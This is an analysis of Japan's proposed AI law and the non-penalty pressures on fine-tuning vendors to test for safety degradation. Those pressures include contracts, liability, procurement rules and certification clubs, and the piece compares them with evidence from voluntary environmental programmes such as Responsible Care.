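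The group has not proposed an amount for any fine. Its officials have compared foreign laws, including those that allow fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide sales in the European Union and up to a million dollars in California.

How much officials could learn through the new powers depends partly on J-AISI. A Cabinet Office slide on the Act's guidelines had already mentioned technical evaluation of AI models by the institute. If officials could demand a provider's test results and J-AISI could repeat the tests, officials would no longer have to trust the provider's account of the results. The outline does not specify the extent of the institute's new role.

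### Which companies the duties would cover

The duties would apply to "AI service providers", which the group defines as those who provide information-processing services that use AI. The AI would have to be capable enough to play a central part in causing grave harm, and people in Japan would have to use the service to some extent. The risks covered are limited to serious social disruption caused by misuse, such as cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or by AI behaving unexpectedly. Foreign providers would be covered too. Companies and people who only use AI would not face penalties, according to Kyodo.

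The insurer's model meets almost none of these criteria. It is small, only a few dozen clerks use it, and a false injury claim is fraud, which is not on the list. The group also wants to consider excluding services whose specifications make them low-risk, for example because they are specialised for one purpose.

That last exclusion would be safer if it were based on what the software can do after someone has tried to get round its restrictions, rather than on what the provider sells it for. A model fine-tuned for insurance usually keeps most of its general knowledge, as Llama did in the LoRA experiments by Guo and colleagues. If a highly capable model were fine-tuned in the same way, calling it a specialised service would not make it less able to explain a cyberattack.

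The group has not decided how to measure capability either. Its officials noted that the European Union presumes a general-purpose model to carry systemic risk once its training takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that California's threshold is 10²⁶. Customisers come nowhere near these figures with their own training. The Nomura Research Institute ran eight chips for 240 hours per model. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ operations a second without a pause, that makes

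8 × 240 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7 × 10²¹

operations, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. So a Japanese rule that counted only a company's own training would exempt practically every fine-tuning vendor, including one working on a very powerful base model. A member of the group objected to relying on computing power for a different reason, namely that the amount needed will fall, and wanted capability measured as well. Measuring capability would also suit customised models better, since a fine-tuned copy of a dangerous model is likely to be about as capable as the original.

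### Companies that build in someone else's AI

In early November it was still undecided which companies in the chain the law should regulate. In its outline of 18 November, the group tentatively takes the view that when a company builds another company's AI into its own service, it is reasonable for the upstream provider to take the safety measures. For the sake of innovation, the group also wants to "consider carefully" before imposing the same duties on all companies that merely build in AI whose safety the law already ensures.

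A company that uses a model as supplied can sensibly rely on the developer's safety tests. A firm that connects its website to a developer's service has no access to the model's weights and often no engineers who understand them. If ten thousand such firms each had to repeat the developer's tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, they would spend a great deal and learn very little. The instructions and documents a firm gives the model can change its behaviour somewhat, but the developer's filters stay in place and the developer can watch for misuse.

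Fine-tuning undermines the reasoning, because the integrator no longer "merely" builds in the AI whose safety the law has secured. It has made a different model from the one the upstream provider tested, and Khan and colleagues found that tests of a base model are a poor guide to the safety of models derived from it.

If the integrator uses the developer's own fine-tuning service, however, the developer still holds the finished model and can test and filter it. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was safer after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service than before. Leaving the duty with the developer could work for models customised this way, provided the law makes clear that the duty covers them too.

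The group puts the duty on the upstream company because that company can secure the model. After fine-tuning, the company that can do this is the one that last changed the weights, since it has the model from before and after the training and can compare them. So if a vendor does the training on its own machines, by the group's reasoning the vendor should check the model, as it is the insurer's upstream provider. If the insurer then fine-tuned the model again, the insurer would have to check it.

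Giving every customiser the full duties of OpenAI or Anthropic would burden many companies whose models are fine. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found only small changes in safety in most of the models they tuned. The outline cautions against applying the same duties across the board, which leaves room for a lighter duty, such as requiring customisers to test a model before and after they change it and keep the result.

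The table shows one interpretation of how the outline would apply to different arrangements. Every row except the last is for a highly capable model.

| Arrangement | Who would probably have the duty |
|---|---|
| Integrator uses the model through its developer's service, unchanged | The developer |
| Integrator fine-tunes it on the developer's service | The developer, though the outline does not address customised versions |
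| Vendor fine-tunes downloaded weights and runs the result as a service for the Japanese market | The vendor, if enough people use it |
| Vendor fine-tunes downloaded weights and hands the model to a client for internal use | Possibly nobody |
| The invented insurer and its vendor | Nobody |

### Open-weight models

The fourth row of the table is the hardest case. A vendor that hands over a file may not be providing an information-processing service, and a client whose own staff use the model looks like a user. If the original developer only published the weights and runs no service in Japan, it also seems unlikely to count as a service provider under the group's definition. The integrator would then have no upstream provider with a legal duty, so the case would not meet the outline's condition that the law already secures the safety of the AI being built in.

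At the group's first meeting, a member asked what to do about open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify. The outline, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, contains no specific answer.

Orders would also work less well for open-weight models. If the government ordered the operator of an online service to restore its safeguards, users would get the corrected version as soon as the operator installed it. An order to the developer of an open-weight model might improve the next release, but it would not change the copies companies already had. The government would need to order whoever is running each copy to fix it, and officials would first have to know that the copy exists, which is difficult to detect.

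Limiting the scope to highly capable AI keeps this gap small for now if the threshold is high. Most of the Japanese customisation described so far involves models of modest size, which a capability threshold set near today's leading systems would leave to the Guidelines, as the group intends. The gap would grow as open-weight models became more capable.

### What the companies asked for

The group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office lists the submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI as not public. 日本時事新聞 summarises three of the others.

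Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group that voluntary efforts by AI developers are "insufficient" on their own. It supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It wanted some requirements to be binding, including reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also asked that one evaluation and one report be valid in several countries, and that companies' existing reports under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process count towards the legal duty.

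This is a notable concession from a company that the law would regulate, but it concerns only developers. A six-monthly report on Anthropic's own models would not cover a model that a Tokyo vendor had fine-tuned from another developer's weights.

Google asked the government to avoid a rigid approach and not to impose duties that apply before a company releases its AI. It wanted any incident reporting to match the existing system for cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. That would keep the number of reports manageable, but safeguards can weaken long before serious damage occurs, and Google's proposal would not require anyone to report the weakening.

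Google went further than the outline on another point, saying that safety standards should apply to all businesses, whatever their size or country of origin and whether or not their models are open-weight. Google publishes some open-weight models and sells access to other models, so it has an interest in both approaches. As stated, its principle would not automatically exempt a small vendor that fine-tunes downloaded weights.

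SB Intuitions, the SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, was mainly worried about the burden on companies. It asked that officials demand only the information they need and not make companies hand over trade secrets without good cause. It also argued that if the rules failed to reach services run from abroad, the burden would fall on domestic companies that take precautions, so the system should work the same way wherever a provider or its servers are located. Members of the group had raised the same fear at their first meeting.

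The outline accommodates much of this by providing for consistency with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets, no duplicate paperwork and coverage of foreign services. But the group has not yet explained how it would enforce an order against a provider with no office or staff in Japan. At the end of November, the government had also not yet settled the capability threshold or the detailed criteria for deciding which providers the law would cover.

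## Why a company might follow a rule that carries no penalty

The Tokyo vendor would not break any law by delivering an untested model to the insurer, and the bill that the government outlined in November 2026 would probably not change that. But the vendor could lose the insurer's business or have to compensate someone its model had harmed. The ministries rely on risks like these, instead of fines, to get companies to follow the guidelines.

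### What care costs and what it saves

Breaking a company's expected loss from carelessness into parts shows where the pressure on it could come from. If it considers only money, it takes care when:

c < q × d × (R + D + F)

Here c is the cost of care, q is how much care lowers the chance of harm, and d is the chance that someone traces the harm to the company. R is the business it would then lose, D the damages it would pay, and F any fine. The basic argument comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described offenders as weighing what they gain from a crime against the chance and size of the punishment.

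Suppose a careful vendor spends ¥3 million on the before-and-after test, some Japanese test questions about insurance, and repairs to the model. Suppose also that this lowers the chance of a serious incident by five percentage points. An incident traced to the vendor would cost it ¥500 million in lost business and damages.

| Chance of tracing the harm (d) | Fine (F) | Expected saving from care | Does care pay? |
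|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | ¥2.5 million | No |
| 20% | None | ¥5 million | Yes |
| 10% | ¥100 million | ¥3 million | Breaks even |

These figures are only illustrative, but doubling d doubles the saving from care whatever the figures are. To achieve the same with a fine, the government would have to set it at ¥500 million, equal to all the vendor's other losses combined. Without a fine, care saves the vendor more than it costs once d exceeds 12 per cent.

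For the vendor, d is the chance that someone notices the harm, traces it to the assistant rather than the clerk who used it, and then traces it to the vendor's fine-tuning rather than the base model. If the chances of these three steps were 50, 40 and 50 per cent, d would be 10 per cent. Records of the assistant's answers would make the second step more likely, and safety scores from before and after fine-tuning would make the third more likely.

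The vendor can also make care cheaper by testing first and repairing only the models that need it. If the test costs ¥200,000 and one model in four needs the other ¥2.8 million of work, care costs ¥900,000 on average. Care then pays once d passes 3.6 per cent, provided the test catches the damaged models. So fairly weak pressure might be enough to get a well-informed vendor to run the test.

Small companies are a harder case. A vendor worth ¥100 million can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. Even with d at 20 per cent, care would save it at most ¥1 million. A bigger fine would make no difference to such a company, which economists call judgment-proof.

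### What the formula leaves out

A vendor that has never heard of safety degradation doesn't make this calculation. It in effect assumes that q is zero, so no fine is large enough to make testing look worthwhile. A clear sentence in the Guidelines would probably do more than a penalty to get this vendor to test, although the vendor could also learn about the problem from news of a competitor's penalty.

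A company may follow a rule more from habit than from calculation. Software engineers commonly rerun a standard set of tests whenever they change a program. If a vendor adds 100 harmful requests to that set, its engineers will run the safety test after every change without anyone having to decide that it is worth the money. Professional norms can have a similar effect, because an engineer who thinks of safety testing as part of the job may refuse to hand over an untested model.

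Other omitted factors make care less likely. The manager who decides whether to test may earn a bonus for delivering on time and may leave before any harm appears. People also judge small chances badly. A vendor might estimate d at 1 per cent when it is 10 per cent, or at 50 per cent just after a scandal.

### Reputation and official advice

Reputation is the strongest check on a company when customers can judge the quality of what they buy. The insurer can see that the assistant is quick and accurate, but not that the model has become more willing to help with fraud, so it may recommend the vendor to others until something goes wrong.

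The insurer's reputation is more at risk than the vendor's because the insurer's name is on the service. A policyholder who suffers harm will blame the insurer and has probably never heard of the vendor. Much of the reputational pressure therefore falls first on the integrator and reaches the vendor only if the integrator passes it on.

Officials can add pressure through requests and advice that a company has no legal duty to follow, known in Japan as administrative guidance. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from treating a company worse for declining, but a company that needs a ministry's goodwill may not want to rely on that protection. The Financial Services Agency licenses insurers and can order them to improve how they operate, so an insurer would take even an informal question from it about AI testing seriously. Fine-tuning vendors need no such licence, but the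 economy ministry (METI) has a little influence over those that hope for public support through programmes such as GENIAC.

Companies may also be cautious because the AI Promotion Act is vague. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) suggests that they may want to follow the Act's guidelines to avoid "other necessary measures", which the state has the power to take but the Act does not define. That risk would probably matter more to a multinational with a compliance department than to a vendor with twenty people.

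### Contracts with clients

The most direct pressure on a vendor comes from its client, which can act before anyone suffers harm. Suppose the insurer withholds the last ¥10 million of the price until the vendor hands over safety scores for both the base model and the fine-tuned one. The vendor then has to spend up to ¥3 million to collect the ¥10 million, whatever the values of q and d.

In February 2025, METI published a checklist for such contracts, *AIの利用・開発に関する契約チェックリスト*, partly for companies with no experience of AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie counts 37 items on what the client gives the vendor and 29 on what the vendor delivers, and says AI providers should expect clients to use the checklist in negotiations.

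METI's checklist is mainly about data. It tells clients to check whether the vendor may use their records to train models for others, pass the records on, or keep them after the contract ends. These checks make sense for an insurer that hands over recordings of its customers' calls, but the checklist has no item on whether the vendor retested the model's safety after changing it.

The checklist also has a category for customised services, in which a provider adds functions to another company's general-purpose AI service. METI describes the additions as something other than an AI model, such as a database. Elsewhere in the checklist, METI discusses training on a client's documents, but mostly the risk that the data will be leaked or misused.

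Some items could still cover a safety test. METI suggests checking whether the vendor has a duty to complete the work, what conditions the work must meet to be accepted, and what happens if the vendor breaches a warranty. The insurer could make the before-and-after scores one of the acceptance conditions. METI notes that contracts for existing AI services sometimes contain broad disclaimers of warranty, whereas development contracts quite often require the product to match an agreed specification. Clients can also negotiate development contracts individually, so the insurer would have a better chance of getting the clause than a company that signs up for a standard service.

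The vendor's duties also depend partly on the type of contract. A contract for work (請負) requires the vendor to complete the job and makes it liable for defects, while a quasi-mandate (準委任) requires only that it do the job with proper care. METI advises against making too much of this distinction, because the parties can agree their own terms and a careless vendor can be in breach under either type. It also points out that a model's performance is difficult to guarantee because the model's behaviour comes from data. Requiring the vendor to report two scores avoids this difficulty, because the vendor doesn't have to promise what the scores will be.

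METI's checklist leaves out the clauses that decide how much a careless vendor pays, including indemnities, limits on liability, and termination. METI recommends that companies examine these clauses carefully, but a client that checks only the listed items could miss one that limits the vendor's liability to the price of the contract. If that price were ¥20 million, D would be at most ¥20 million for the insurer's own claims.

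Clients may also struggle to find out about their provider's own suppliers. According to METI's *AI利活用に伴う契約時の留意事項の検討 第3回検討会 議事要旨* (2024), a member of the expert group behind the checklist suggested warning clients to check the contract between their provider and the company that supplies its base model. Another view in the group was that pressing providers to disclose the details of those contracts would be excessive. METI advises clients in the final checklist to review the upstream terms as far as possible, and accepts that some vendors can't reveal them. Commercial secrecy may justify withholding the price of a base model, but it is a weaker reason to withhold its name and version, which the insurer needs for a comparison.

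The checklist puts audit clauses under security. METI suggests a third-party audit or a certificate under a security standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. A client could extend the clause to safety tests by adding a few words, and the right to inspect would raise d even if the client seldom used it.

### The base developer's licence

The developer of the base model could require customisers to test for safety degradation as a condition of using it. Licences for open-weight models vary a lot. Meta's licence for Llama forbids uses such as fraud, and in the Llama 2 documentation Meta told developers to run safety tests suited to their application before release. The Qwen and OpenAI models that the Nomura Research Institute adapted carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that allows modification, places almost no limits on use and disclaims any warranty.

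Meta would find even a strict licence hard to enforce against the Tokyo vendor. It doesn't know that the vendor's model exists, and a vendor that weakened the model's refusals by accident could argue that it had never used the model for fraud. A stricter licence might also drive customisers to models with looser terms. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can enforce its terms much more easily.

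### The government as a customer

Ministries buy AI systems too, and the rules for those purchases are stricter than the Guidelines. *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (Digital Agency, 2026), known as DS-920, requires ministries to manage the risks of the systems they procure. The agency labels DS-920 "Normative", which means ministries must follow it in government information systems. These rules bind the ministries, but a vendor that can't meet them loses the sale.

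Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, counts 33 requirements on the procurement checklist, 20 of which apply in principle to every system within its scope. One of these is that the ministry can identify the model and its version. Applicants for ASPIC's private certificate may withhold that information.

The contract checklist in DS-920 covers logs of inputs and outputs. It also calls for the supplier to agree in advance to provide data and cooperate with audits if something goes wrong. That would raise d considerably, because investigators would have records to work from. Hamamoto, whose company sells AI services to businesses, lists a contractual duty to recheck quality and safety after a major model update as a lesson for private buyers. Retraining on a new batch of transcripts could reasonably count as a major update, though a supplier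 might disagree if the contract didn't define the term.

In October 2025 slides on the first version, the Digital Agency also said that ministries should regularly verify a system's safety and quality after it goes into use. But in the current version, the agency accepts that suppliers may be unable to guarantee a given level of accuracy, and suggests contracts for technical help with improving the model in such cases.

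None of this binds the insurer, but a vendor that sells to both ministries and companies may find it easier to use one testing routine for all its clients. Private buyers can also copy the checklists, as Hamamoto recommends. DS-920 won't affect a vendor that sells only to private companies that haven't heard of it.

### Directors and insurance

Directors of Japanese companies must manage the business with due care, and shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf if they don't. Clifford Chance expects that, after an incident involving AI, following the Act's guidelines would count in the directors' favour. This gives the insurer's board a reason to ask what its managers have done about AI. Shareholder lawsuits are less of a threat to a small vendor whose directors own all the shares, because there are no other shareholders to sue them. But outsiders can also sue directors personally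 for harm caused by gross negligence in their duties, so a small company's directors may have to pay even if the company can't.

Liability insurance can weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose the vendor's ¥500 million loss consists of ¥200 million in lost business and ¥300 million in damages, and d is 20 per cent. If an underwriter covers the damages and charges every vendor the same premium, the vendor's expected saving from care falls from ¥5 million to ¥2 million, which no longer covers a ¥3 million outlay. If the underwriter instead takes ¥1.5 million off the premium for vendors that show their test results, the total benefit rises to ¥3.5 million, which is more than the outlay.

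An underwriter needs a rough estimate of how far testing reduces claims before offering such a discount. METI says Japan still has too few court decisions on harm from AI to show how liability law applies, so underwriters have little evidence for that estimate. They could still ask for the scores before selling a policy, much as a fire insurer asks about sprinklers.

### Liability for damages

METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) is meant to make liability more predictable. It mainly covers harm to people outside the companies that develop, provide or use an AI system. It creates no new rules, and the courts may disagree with it. Under the Civil Code's general rule, a victim has to prove that the company was negligent, that it infringed a legally protected interest, and that this caused damage. A company is negligent if it could have foreseen the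 harm and failed in a duty to avoid it.

How much each company must do depends on whether the AI assists human judgement or replaces it.

| | AI that assists | AI that replaces |
|---|---|---|
| How people use it | A person makes the final judgement | People rely on its output without a final check |
| What the user must do | Judge with the care the task always required | Build a sound process around the AI and run it properly |
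| What the developer or provider must do | Explain limits and risks, and sometimes design against risks the user can't easily handle | The same duties, to a higher standard |

METI puts most current AI in the first column. To belong in the second, an AI must bring benefits that would be hard to get with a person making the final decision, and it must be accurate and safe enough, usually at least as good as a reasonable person doing the same work. The cash machine is the model for this category. In rulings on unauthorised withdrawals in 1993 and 2003, the Supreme Court looked at how the bank had set up and managed the whole system, because no clerk had decided the individual case.

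The insurer's assistant belongs in the first column as long as a clerk reads its answers and decides what to tell the caller. If the clerk passes on a false statement about cover, the insurer is the most likely to be sued. In a related example about AI agents, METI says that courts may readily expect extra care from a company explaining things to consumers, and that the company might be at fault if it assigns too few staff to check the AI's answers.

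The vendor's risk of liability is much lower. In one of METI's examples, which closely resembles the vendor's position, a company fine-tunes another company's language model to help lawyers and connects it to a legal database. A lawyer relies on the model's analysis without checking it, several of the precedents it cites turn out not to exist, and the client loses the case. METI thinks the lawyer would very probably be liable, but finds it hard to imagine that the fine-tuning company or the base developer would be, provided they had clearly explained their products' limits.

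That reasoning works for errors that a lawyer should catch, but weakened safeguards are harder to detect. The insurer can't tell from reading a few answers that the model has become six times as likely to help with fraud. METI accepts that developers and providers may have to design against risks that users can't easily foresee or control, and the loss of refusals is probably one of them. The vendor must also explain important risks that are reasonably foreseeable given the science of the time. Researchers have warned since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards, so it is getting harder for a vendor to claim that it didn't know.

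The vendor would be in a worse position if it knew about the risk. METI says that a company would be liable if it supplied a route-planning system knowing that the system tended strongly to send drivers down dangerous roads. By analogy, a vendor that measured the rise from 2 to 12 in 100 and delivered the model anyway would be in serious trouble. Avoiding the measurement so as not to know would also be risky, because negligence depends on what a company could have foreseen as well as on what it knew.

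Many harmful requests also involve a second wrongdoer. Suppose a dishonest clerk gets the assistant to draft a false injury claim, and the driver named in it loses money. The driver could sue the clerk, but might also claim that the vendor had helped. *METI Publishes “Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability”* (Shirane and Yasuda, 2026), a summary of METI's guidance, explains that such a claim depends largely on how likely and how serious the harm was, and whether the vendor could have recognised the danger. Supplying a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses doesn't usually meet this test. The risk of liability grows if similar trouble recurs, or if the vendor carries on after complaints.

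Courts have occasionally gone further. METI cites a 2017 case in which the Tokyo High Court held that someone who had rented an office to a fraudulent investment company had negligently aided the fraud. It is unknown whether a court would treat a careless fine-tuner the same way.

#### Software and the Product Liability Act

Under the Product Liability Act, a victim doesn't have to prove negligence, only that a product lacked the safety it should normally have had and that this caused injury or property damage. But the Act applies only to movable goods, so it doesn't cover software by itself. If a manufacturer put a fine-tuned model in a warehouse robot and the robot injured someone, the victim could sue over the robot under the Act, but a person harmed by the insurer's assistant would have to prove negligence.

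The European Union has changed its product liability law to treat software as a product, and member states have until December 2026 to adopt the change. If Japan made a similar reform, people harmed by customised models would not have to prove negligence. They would still have to prove that the model was defective, and a model that occasionally gives a bad answer isn't necessarily defective.

#### How the Guidelines count in court

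Following the ministries' Guidelines can help a company defend itself against a claim of negligence. METI says that if a company analysed its risks in line with the Guidelines but still met a peculiar risk that was hard to foresee, it could cite that analysis as evidence that it wasn't negligent. It could also cite reasonable precautions it took against expected risks. Whether the company followed the Guidelines doesn't decide the case by itself.

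In this way, non-binding advice can have a legal effect without a penalty. But courts can give weight only to what the advice contains. The main text of the Guidelines doesn't specifically call for a safety test after fine-tuning, so a vendor that skipped the test could still claim to have followed them. A clear recommendation to test would make skipping the test harder to defend.

#### Proving that fine-tuning did it

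The victim has to prove negligence, but the vendor holds most of the evidence. A court can order the vendor to produce documents, and if the vendor refuses or destroys them, the court may accept the victim's account of what they contained. If the vendor objects that the documents are technical secrets, the court weighs that objection against the need for evidence. An order is also of little use if the vendor never ran a test, because there are no scores to produce.

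Judges have sometimes eased the burden of proof in other fields. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a doctor who ignores the precautions on a drug's package insert is presumed negligent unless they had a good reason. A base developer's written advice to test after fine-tuning seems similar to such an insert. METI warns that courts can't simply transfer these precedents to AI, but it thinks a similar presumption might be justified in exceptional cases, such as when life or health is at stake.

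Proving the cause is harder still. METI gives the example of an inspection system that should detect 90 per cent of foreign objects but detects only 70 per cent. Out of 100 objects it misses 30, and the better system would have missed about 10 of those too. If a missed object hurts someone, there is therefore roughly a two-thirds chance that the better system would have detected it. Japanese courts require "a high degree of probability", and two-thirds may not be enough.

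By the same arithmetic, the insurer's case is fairly strong. The fine-tuned model gives 12 harmful answers where the original gave 2, so fine-tuning accounts for 10 of the 12, or about 83 per cent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured a rise from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent in Llama after training on maths, for which the share would be only 26 per cent. Both shares assume that fine-tuning added harmful answers without preventing any that the original would have given.

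A model is easier to test than most causes of harm because an expert can repeat the event. If the original model refuses the clerk's request all 50 times and the fine-tuned one complies 30 times out of 50, there is little doubt that the fine-tuning was the cause. The expert needs the exact request, the standing instruction and both sets of weights, so the victim's case may depend on whether the companies kept them.

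In lawsuits over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, two courts instead awarded some plaintiffs a share of their losses in line with the probability that they had the disease. METI doubts that this would help in many AI cases, partly because the probability would be so hard to estimate.

METI's experts didn't examine cases in which the developer, the provider and the business user are all separate companies, or cases that involve open-source AI. So if Ricoh and Sompo Japan both fine-tuned a model that someone else had released, a victim would have to work out whose training caused the damage, with almost no official guidance on how to divide responsibility. A vendor estimating D in advance may reasonably conclude that it is small.

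### Escalation

Regulators may be able to make these pressures stronger. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the wide base with advice and persuasion. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally measures such as taking away the company's licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

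The harsh penalties at the top are meant to make companies take the advice at the bottom seriously, so that the regulator seldom has to impose them. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators should not start with punishment, since many managers want to behave responsibly and resent being treated as criminals. They also warn against relying on persuasion alone, because less scrupulous companies will exploit it.

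Japan has built only the lower part of the pyramid for the Tokyo vendor. Officials can advise the vendor and ask it questions. They may also be able to publish its name, according to Chambers, or take one of the Act's undefined "other necessary measures". But they can't fine it or order it to repair a model. The November draft would add orders and penalties for highly capable AI, but the vendor's model is well below that level. Even a full pyramid would do little to change d, because officials can't escalate until they notice a problem.

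### Voluntary programmes as clubs

The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski offer a different explanation in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), a study of companies that adopt environmental standards the law doesn't require. They compare voluntary programmes to clubs whose members accept costly obligations in exchange for a good reputation that outsiders can't share. Customers, neighbours and regulators then treat the members better.

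A club has to attract members and stop them from cheating. Strict rules make the club's reputation more valuable but deter companies from joining. Lax rules attract more members, but customers then learn very little from a company's membership. A member can also benefit from the club's reputation without following its rules, so Prakash and Potoski emphasise independent audits, publication of the results, and punishment by the club.

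Suppose membership is worth B to a vendor, and the club has a chance a of catching and expelling a member that skips the work. The vendor does the work when a × B is greater than the cost of the work, c. If B is ¥20 million and c is ¥3 million, a has to be above 15 per cent. The club can reach that figure by checking enough members. These checks have a big advantage over a lawsuit because they don't have to wait until someone has been harmed.

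By this standard, the Guidelines are not a club, because any company can say that it follows them, and no one keeps a list of members or expels a company for making a false claim. A careful vendor can't use them to distinguish itself from a careless one. ASPIC's certificate is closer to a club, because ASPIC charges a fee, uses reviewers and can expel companies. If ASPIC added before-and-after scores and sometimes checked them, it would have most of what Prakash and Potoski recommend, though it would also have to admit vendors that deliver models directly to clients.

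### The threat of legislation

Companies may also follow voluntary rules to avoid binding ones. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), by Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, argues that an industry will accept a voluntary agreement if it costs less than the law that might otherwise follow, allowing for the chance that the law never passes. Agreements therefore tend to be weaker when the threat of a law is weak.

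The threat of a law gives an industry as a whole much more reason to behave well than it gives a single company. Suppose a law would cost each of 500 fine-tuning vendors ¥10 million, and good behaviour by all of them would lower the chance of that law by 40 percentage points. Good behaviour is then worth ¥4 million to each vendor, more than the ¥3 million it costs. But if each vendor contributes equally, one vendor acting alone lowers the chance by only 0.08 points, which is worth ¥8,000 to it, so every vendor would prefer to leave the work to the others.

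An industry association can partly solve this problem by making good behaviour a condition of membership. A large company such as NTT or SoftBank may also act alone, because the government is likely to notice what it does. Small vendors face little threat of new regulation for now, since the government has said existing laws and guidelines will continue to govern less capable AI.

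## How voluntary programmes have performed in other industries

Economists have argued since the 1990s about whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces, and most of the evidence concerns pollution in the United States. Larger factories there must by law report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare what companies promised with what they did. Nobody has comparable figures for fine-tuned models. Some of the differences between fine-tuning vendors and chemical plants make voluntary rules more likely to work for the vendors.

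### Selection bias

Suppose 30 of 100 fine-tuning vendors sign a pledge to test their models. A year later, the signatories' models comply with 3 in 100 harmful requests and the other vendors' models with 8 in 100. The pledge may not have caused this difference, because those 30 vendors may already have been more careful than the others before they signed.

Let Y₁ be a company's result if it joins a programme and Y₀ its result if it doesn't. A researcher who compares joiners with everyone else sees the sum of two differences:

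(average Y₁ of joiners − average Y₀ of joiners) + (average Y₀ of joiners − average Y₀ of the others)

The first bracket is the effect of the programme on the companies that joined it. The second is selection bias, the gap that would have existed without the programme. In the example, the first could be zero and the second minus 5. Nobody can observe how a company that joined would have done if it had stayed out, so researchers have to estimate it.

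The bias can also make a good programme look bad, because companies with poor records may join to look respectable. Lenox (2004) discusses this problem, known as adverse selection, in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. The paper also discusses moral hazard, where a company makes less effort once it has joined, and free riding, where a company benefits from other companies' efforts without making its own.

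Researchers have three common ways of dealing with selection. They can compare each company with itself before and after it joined, but they learn only from the companies that switched. They can match each joiner with a similar company that stayed out, but only on characteristics they have data for. Or they can look for an "instrument", something that makes a company more likely to join and affects its pollution only through joining, and use only the differences in membership that the instrument explains. Critics usually dispute that the instrument affects pollution only through joining. Choosing participants by lottery avoids these problems, but among the studies described here only the one in Gujarat did so.

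### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles Japan's approach in that companies choose their own targets and methods. The American industry's trade association started it in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and polls showed that the public blamed chemical companies in general. The association required its members to take part. They adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which called for continuing reductions in waste but didn't specify amounts. Each company's chief executive signed a self-assessment every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but never did so in the first decade.

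*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below those expected for its size and type. Companies that polluted heavily for their type of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared companies with themselves over time, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm. They found no sign that it reduced members' pollution.

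Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half in those years, so the association could truthfully have cited a large improvement. Non-members also began to improve faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

In an early draft of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that few companies changed their membership during the period, which makes before-and-after comparisons imprecise. They also distrust the production figures behind King and Lenox's estimates of plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

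In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using a company's other plants as an instrument for membership. If Dow Chemical is under pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, it has more reason to join the programme, and its Louisiana plant then joins too, although nothing has changed there. They found that members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution from all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership offset roughly four years of reductions.

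That result assumes that Dow doesn't use in Louisiana what it learns in New Jersey, which is a strong assumption for a company with a central engineering department. The early draft, which used a smaller sample, also found smaller increases, and only in some of its tests. It seems safer to conclude that membership didn't reduce pollution than to rely on the figure of 15.9 per cent.

The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year. This was a reduction of 69.3 per cent, which implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme. When they matched similar plants instead of using an instrumental variable, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent on the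 same base. The benefit may also have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that either the programme helped mainly at first or the rest of the industry caught up.

It makes sense that voluntary programmes would reduce accidents more than emissions, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and gets into the news, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on neighbours. Weakened safeguards are more like emissions. The vendor in the insurance example loses nothing when its model helps someone word a false injury claim, and probably never hears about it.

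### What outside certification added

Members also often broke promises that were easy to check. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58 per cent responded and 17 per cent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the facilities called. In 1996 the association introduced peer reviews, in which people from other companies looked at a member's procedures. When the group repeated its exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

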